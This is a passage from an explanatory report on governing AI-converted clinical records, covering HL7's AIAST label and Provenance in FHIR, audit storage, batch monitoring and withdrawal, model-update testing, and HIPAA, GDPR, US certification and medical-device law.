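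Some errors are more harmful than others, but the total counts them all equally. If the 1,000 notes produced 300 allergy entries, checking every one would take at most another 1.7 hours and would be worth doing even if the model was confident about them. The audit of 753 accepted entries would add about 4.2 hours, though a hospital wouldn't need to repeat it for every batch.

The result also depends heavily on how well the confidence scores identify wrong entries. If they were no better than chance, the 2,000 referred entries would contain only 100 wrong ones. Selective review would then correct 80 errors instead of 280 and leave 420 wrong entries in the records.

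## Labelling, tracing and governing converted records

Some errors will get past the reviewers, so a hospital has to be able to find converted entries and correct them. A doctor who adds penicillin to an allergy list has usually just talked to the patient, while a converter may add it based on only two words in a note. The two resulting AllergyIntolerance resources can look exactly the same.

### How an unmarked error spreads

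Suppose a converter attributes the mother's breast cancer to the woman in the example note, and nothing marks the entry as converted. Her hospital sends the coded record to a second hospital. A doctor there writes "history of breast cancer" in a new note, and the second hospital's converter extracts it with an accurate quotation. When the second hospital sends its record back, the first hospital seems to have two independent sources for the cancer, although both come from "Mother breast ca".

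Checking the quotation no longer reveals the mistake, because the second note contains those words. Only someone who traced the statement back to the first note would find the error.

Conversion errors can also get into the training data for later models. Essen built training letters from its structured data. If a hospital did the same after several years of automatic conversion, some of the "correct" answers would be an earlier model's mistakes. The new model would learn to repeat them, and a test set from the same records would count them as correct. The hospital can leave converted entries out of training and testing only if it knows which ones they are.

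### The AIAST label

HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* is a guide to marking data that AI has produced or changed. Its definition of AI covers any software logic that might later affect confidence in the data, such as logic that identifies medical concepts in a clinical note. Even a converter that uses only a dictionary and rules therefore seems to count as AI.

The main requirement is that every such resource carry the code AIAST, for "Artificial Intelligence asserted", in its `meta.security` field. All resource types have this field in the same place, so software can check it without a second query. HL7 also allows labels on single elements. Suppose a doctor typed "T2DM" into the problem list and a converter added only the SNOMED CT code. With placeholders for the formal identifiers, the Condition could look like this:

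```json
{
  "resourceType": "Condition",
  "meta": {
    "security": [
      {
        "system": "(identifier of HL7's observation values)",
        "code": "AIAST",
        "display": "Artificial Intelligence asserted"
      },
      {
        "system": "(identifier of HL7's act codes)",
        "code": "PROCESSINLINELABEL"
      }
    ]
  },
  "clinicalStatus": { "coding": [{ "code": "active" }] },
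  "code": {
    "coding": [{
      "extension": [{
        "url": "(identifier of the inline label extension)",
        "valueCoding": {
          "system": "(identifier of HL7's observation values)",
          "code": "AIAST"
        }
      }],
      "system": "(identifier of SNOMED CT)",
      "code": "44054006",
      "display": "Type 2 diabetes mellitus"
    }],
    "text": "T2DM"
  },
  "subject": { "reference": "Patient/example" }
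}
```

The second code in `meta.security` means that software should look for labels further down in the resource. The extension marks the SNOMED CT code as the converter's work, and the doctor's own words have no label. If the converter had written the whole Condition, the AIAST code at the top would be enough.

The label doesn't show how much the AI contributed or whether a person checked the entry. A penicillin reaction that a pharmacist confirmed with the patient carries the same code as one nobody has checked. In a hospital that converts every note, much of the record would have the label, and doctors might soon stop noticing it. The screen should therefore also show the review status, which has to come from a source other than the label.

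A missing label is weak evidence that a person wrote the entry. HL7 relies on the sending system to declare that it used AI, and its guide doesn't cover detecting undeclared use. The guide doesn't yet support HL7's older formats (v2 messages and CDA documents), so the label may disappear when a record passes through a system that uses them. A doctor who reads a converted entry and retypes it also creates an unlabelled copy.

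### Provenance

FHIR has a separate resource, Provenance, for recording where data came from. HL7 makes it optional for AI output but sets rules for its form. Here is a simplified version for two facts from the example note:

```json
{
  "resourceType": "Provenance",
  "target": [
    { "reference": "AllergyIntolerance/penicillin" },
    { "reference": "MedicationStatement/metformin" }
  ],
  "occurredDateTime": "2026-06-10T14:05:00Z",
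  "recorded": "2026-06-10T14:20:00Z",
  "reason": [{ "coding": [{ "code": "AIAST" }] }],
  "agent": [
    {
      "type": { "text": "Author" },
      "who": { "reference": "Device/converter-7" }
    },
    {
      "type": { "text": "Verifier" },
      "who": { "reference": "Practitioner/pharmacist" }
    }
  ],
  "entity": [
    {
      "role": "source",
      "what": { "reference": "DocumentReference/note" }
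    },
    {
      "role": "derivation",
      "what": { "reference": "DocumentReference/prompt-12" }
    },
    {
      "role": "derivation",
      "what": { "reference": "DocumentReference/model-card" }
    }
  ]
}
```

The `target` field lists the output, `agent` lists who or what did the work, and `entity` lists what went in. The AI system appears as a Device resource with its maker and version. FHIR uses Device for software generally, so this doesn't affect whether the law treats the converter as a medical device. The model card describes how developers trained and tested the model and what its limits are.

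In this example, the pharmacist appears as the verifier of both entries. If the pharmacist checked only the penicillin reaction, the metformin entry needs its own Provenance without a verifier. Otherwise, a hospital that reviews only some entries will appear to have reviewed them all.

HL7 warns that prompts need protection because they can include the entire note. It is safer to store the reusable instructions as the prompt and link to the note separately, as in the example. The hospital can then share the instructions without sending the patient's note.

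The source quotation also fits better in Provenance than in the clinical resource. Sam Schifman, who works on the guide, argues that source positions would bloat the resource for recipients who don't need them, according to Health Samurai's report of a developers' meeting, *AI Transparency on FHIR walkthrough* (2026). But a recipient who gets the resource without its Provenance has no quotation to check.

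At the same meeting, Malte Sussdorff described a system that uses the guide in two German practices with about ten doctors. Software transcribes speech, replaces identifying details and sends the text to a language model, which suggests FHIR resources for a doctor to approve. The guide has no specific instructions for such chains of models, so the team saves the transcript as a separate resource with its own Provenance. Saving the intermediate text would also help with scanned letters, because it would show whether an error came from the character recognition or the extraction. Sussdorff said that connecting everything took about an hour with an AI agent and then a day of implementation, which suggests that the effort needn't be a major obstacle for a small system.

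### From the ballot to the current build

HL7 put a first version of the guide to a vote in January 2026 and has since changed it considerably:

| | January 2026 ballot | Later build |
|---|---|---|
| Label on the resource | One of two methods to choose from | Required |
| What the label covers | The whole resource | At least part of the resource |
| Extra codes, such as one for human involvement | Under trial | Removed |
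| Certainty of the AI's conclusion | No field | Optional extension |
| Model card | Several places allowed | A DocumentReference |

Requiring the label is the most important change, because software previously had to search for Provenance to find out whether AI was involved. Now it can check the label, and HL7 prohibits it from treating missing Provenance as a sign that AI wasn't involved. The new certainty field is useful only if the recipient knows whether the sender has calibrated its figures.

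It is unclear whether HL7 has formally published the first edition of the guide. According to the ballot version, no official version existed at that time, and in August the developers were still working towards publication. The later build is labelled "1.0.0 - STU 1" (standard for trial use), but it carries the notice "not an authorized publication" and changes regularly. A hospital naming the guide in a contract should check HL7's directory of published versions and specify an exact version.

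### What to store

A hospital can't reconstruct how an entry came about from the label alone. It should keep the following for each conversion:

| What to keep | Why |
|---|---|
| The original note, in the version the converter read | Someone may have edited the note since |
| The source quotation and its position | To check the fact |
| Exact versions of the model, prompt and other software | To find everything that a faulty version produced |
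| Edition and release of each code system | To tell whether a code was active at the time |
| The converter's first answer and any correction | To measure how often reviewers change its output |
| A list of every note in the batch, including those with no output | To find omissions |
| A list of recipients | To tell them about corrections |

In FHIR, each code has a `version` field for the release of the code system. The record should also state which search index and thresholds were used, because the same model can produce a different code with a different index.

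When a reviewer corrects the converter's first answer, it is useful to keep both versions instead of overwriting the first. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) gives an example from a Medicare pilot of AI-assisted treatment approval. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians had therefore reversed more than half of the AI's non-approvals, a rate that can't be calculated from the final decisions alone.

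### Monitoring and withdrawing a faulty batch

Weekly counts of converted entries can reveal a fault before anyone complains. The Essen hospital writes about 2,700 discharge letters a week. Suppose 10% of them normally produce an allergy entry, or 270 a week. If letters vary independently, the standard deviation is √(2,700 × 0.10 × 0.90), or about 16, so most weeks should fall between roughly 240 and 300. A week with only 210 would strongly suggest that something had changed, perhaps the layout of the letters.

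It also helps to track the share of facts without a code, the number of validation errors, and how often reviewers correct each type of entry. A fall in corrections may mean that the converter has improved or that reviewers have become less careful, so the hospital still needs its random audits.

Now suppose that someone finds that prompt 12 records drugs as current when the note lists them as stopped, and that the hospital has used it for two weeks. At Essen's volume, that would affect up to 5,400 discharge letters. The withdrawal could go like this:

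1. Stop the converter or return to the previous prompt.
2. Find the affected entries by searching for the prompt, for example with `GET [base]/Provenance?entity=DocumentReference/prompt-12`.
3. Warn doctors and suspend any alerts that depend on these entries.
4. Convert the original notes again with the corrected prompt and compare the results.
5. Have people check the differences, starting with the most dangerous drugs.
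6. Correct the wrong entries and inform everyone who received them.

Searching for the AIAST label alone would return the output of every AI system the hospital has used. If an entry should never have existed, such as another patient's disease, the hospital can set its status to `entered-in-error`. That is better than deleting it, because the history should still show what doctors saw when they made a decision. For a Condition, R4 also requires the software to remove `clinicalStatus` at the same time.

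A faulty version may also have missed facts, and a search of Provenance can't find those. The hospital needs the batch list so it can convert every note in the batch again, including those that produced nothing.

### Testing after an update

A new model can be better on average and still fail on notes that the old one handled correctly. The hospital should run both versions on the same test notes and look at the changes in each direction. Suppose the old model gets 1,800 of 2,000 facts right. The new one corrects 50 of the old errors but makes 30 new ones, so accuracy rises from 90% to 91%. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the 80 facts that changed:

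(50 − 30)² / (50 + 30) = 5.0

If the two models were equally accurate, a result above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that suggests, because facts from the same note aren't independent. If two of the 30 new errors are missed penicillin reactions, the hospital should fix them before it switches models, whatever the new model's average accuracy.

A hospital using a hosted model should request an exact version if the provider offers one, because a general model name may later point to a different version. Running a small fixed set of notes through the model every day can reveal unannounced changes. The hospital should also keep some recent notes in the main test set, because doctors' templates change even if the model doesn't.

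When a code system has a new release, software can compare it with the previous one to list the codes that have become inactive, then look for those codes in the dictionary of past mappings, the search index and the stored records. SNOMED CT often links an inactive concept to one or more active ones. Software can usually update the dictionary automatically if SNOMED CT names a direct replacement, but if it gives only possible equivalents, someone has to reread what the doctor wrote. Old records should keep the original code and the release it came from, with any newer code beside it.

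### Local and hosted models

If a hospital runs the model on its own computers, it doesn't send notes to another company that could keep them, train on them or process them in another country. But the hospital becomes responsible for security, updates and hardware, and local copies of prompts and error logs can still leak. A local model trained on real notes may also later reproduce parts of them.

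A hosted service lets an organisation use larger models without buying the hardware. The contract should specify how long the provider keeps the notes, whether its staff can read them, where it processes them and which other companies it uses. These terms are needed even if the connection is encrypted, because the model normally has to process the text unencrypted.

Replacing names before the text leaves the hospital, as the German practices do, reduces the risk but doesn't make a note anonymous. A rare disease and an unusual job can together identify a patient even when the name is gone. The software can also damage the medical content, for example by removing "Crohn" from "Crohn's disease" as if it were a patient's surname. Patient identifiers have to stay in a local table so the software can attach the results to the right person.

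### HIPAA and the GDPR

In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) lets hospitals use patient data for treatment, payment and their own operations without each patient's authorisation. This should cover most conversion for direct care and billing, but research must meet further conditions. A company that processes identifiable notes for a hospital becomes its "business associate" and needs a contract with the hospital that limits how it uses the data.

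HIPAA doesn't restrict properly de-identified data in this way. A hospital can have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small, or it can remove 18 kinds of identifier. The second option keeps only the year of a date, so "stopped 3/5" would lose the date the woman stopped metformin. De-identified notes are therefore more useful for testing a converter than for producing her record.

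The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data special protection but allows its use for medical care and, with safeguards, for research. A hospital needs a contract with any company that processes notes for it, a legal basis for sending notes outside the European Economic Area, and a risk assessment before any large-scale processing. Data with names replaced by codes are still personal data for a hospital that holds the key. The EU's highest court ruled in 2025 that the same data might not be personal for a recipient with no realistic way of identifying anyone, but this is hard to rely on for free-text notes, which often contain enough detail to identify a patient.

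Using a local model doesn't exempt a hospital from the GDPR or HIPAA. The GDPR requires hospitals to take reasonable steps to keep data accurate. If a hospital corrects a patient's data after a request, it must tell the recipients unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. HIPAA gives patients a right to request amendments, and a hospital that accepts one has a similar duty to inform others. Hospitals therefore have legal as well as medical reasons to keep a list of recipients.

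### US certification rules

The US certification programme for health record software is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes. Since January 2025, developers who supply predictive tools with certified software have had to manage each tool's risks and disclose 31 facts about it, including its training data, known risks and test results.

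ONC, the federal office that runs the programme, removes both duties in a new rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for a few provisions that start on 1 January, according to the US Government Accountability Office's report *Department of Health and Human Services*. HTI-5 removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven. The proposal would have removed 34, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026).

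It was never clear whether the old duties covered note conversion. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) defines the covered technology as technology that learns from data, produces output such as a classification or analysis, and is meant to support decisions. A model-based converter that supplies drug alerts arguably fits this definition, but one that only prepares insurance claims probably doesn't.

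ONC justified the change by saying that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures, that preparing them discouraged investment, and that other federal rules cover the safety of algorithms. Nonalgorithmic reports that most commenters opposed the removal, and that some objected that the real readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee such tools. That objection seems right for converters. The person who buys the software needs to know whether it was trained on notes like the hospital's own, even if a doctor on a ward has little use for a list of training data. Hospitals can still require this information in their contracts, and again after each model update.

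The new rule also makes FHIR more central to future certification. ONC says it wants to base new requirements on FHIR connections between systems, so demand for structured records is likely to grow even as the disclosure duties disappear.

### Interpretation and medical-device law

Moving a haemoglobin result from one structured format to another is format conversion, because every value already has its own field. Turning "?PE, CTPA neg" into a refuted embolism requires knowing what the scan looks for, so the converter is interpreting the note in the ordinary sense of the word. A vendor that calls this mere reformatting understates what the software does. Whether the software is a medical device depends mainly on its intended purpose.

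US law excludes patient-record software from the definition of a medical device if its function is to store, transfer, display or "convert formats" and it meets three conditions. Health professionals, or people working under their supervision, must have created or reviewed the records. The records must be part of certified health IT. The function must not be intended to interpret or analyse records for diagnosis or treatment. Separate exclusions cover administrative software and some decision-support software whose basis a clinician can independently review.

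This leaves a converter's status open in some cases. The most likely outcomes are these:

| Use of the converter | Likely position in the US |
|---|---|
| Preparing billing codes for a coder | Outside device law, as administrative support |
| Recording diagnoses that the doctor wrote, with the source beside them | Arguably outside, though the law doesn't specifically address this |
| Adding "anaemia" because of "Hb 9.8" | Harder to exclude, because the software analyses a result |
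| Warning a doctor about a drug on the basis of converted facts | Depends on whether the alert meets the decision-support conditions |

Device law applies to each function separately, so in one hospital a converter outside device law may supply data to an alert that the law covers. Human review makes an error less likely to reach a patient, but it does not alone determine whether device law applies, because the vendor's stated purpose also matters.

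Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, whether software counts as a device also depends on its intended purpose. Software that only stores or transmits records isn't a device, while software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally is, and usually needs assessment by an independent body. In *Snitem*, a 2017 case under the earlier law, the EU's highest court held that software that checks a patient's data for drug interactions and excessive doses is a device, even though it doesn't act on the body. The court also accepted that one program can contain both device and non-device modules. The maker of a converter that only copies facts into the record can reasonably argue that it isn't a device, but the argument is weaker if the maker advertises it as a source for treatment alerts.

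A hospital that builds its own converter, as Essen did, may qualify for an exemption in the EU's medical device regulation for devices that health institutions make for themselves. Among other conditions, the hospital must have a quality management system, explain why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs, and not pass the device on to another organisation. The European Commission proposed changes to both this regulation and the GDPR in late 2025, so hospitals should check the current texts.

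The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that came into force in 2025, may cover a converter even if medical device law doesn't. Its definition of an electronic health record system includes software that lets users convert certain kinds of health data for patient care. Makers of these systems will have to follow common rules for exchanging data and logging access. Most of the regulation applies from March 2027, but the main duties start in March 2029 for patient summaries and prescriptions, and in March 2031 for laboratory results and discharge reports. HL7 Europe (2025) has published basic FHIR guides for R4 and R5 to support the regulation.
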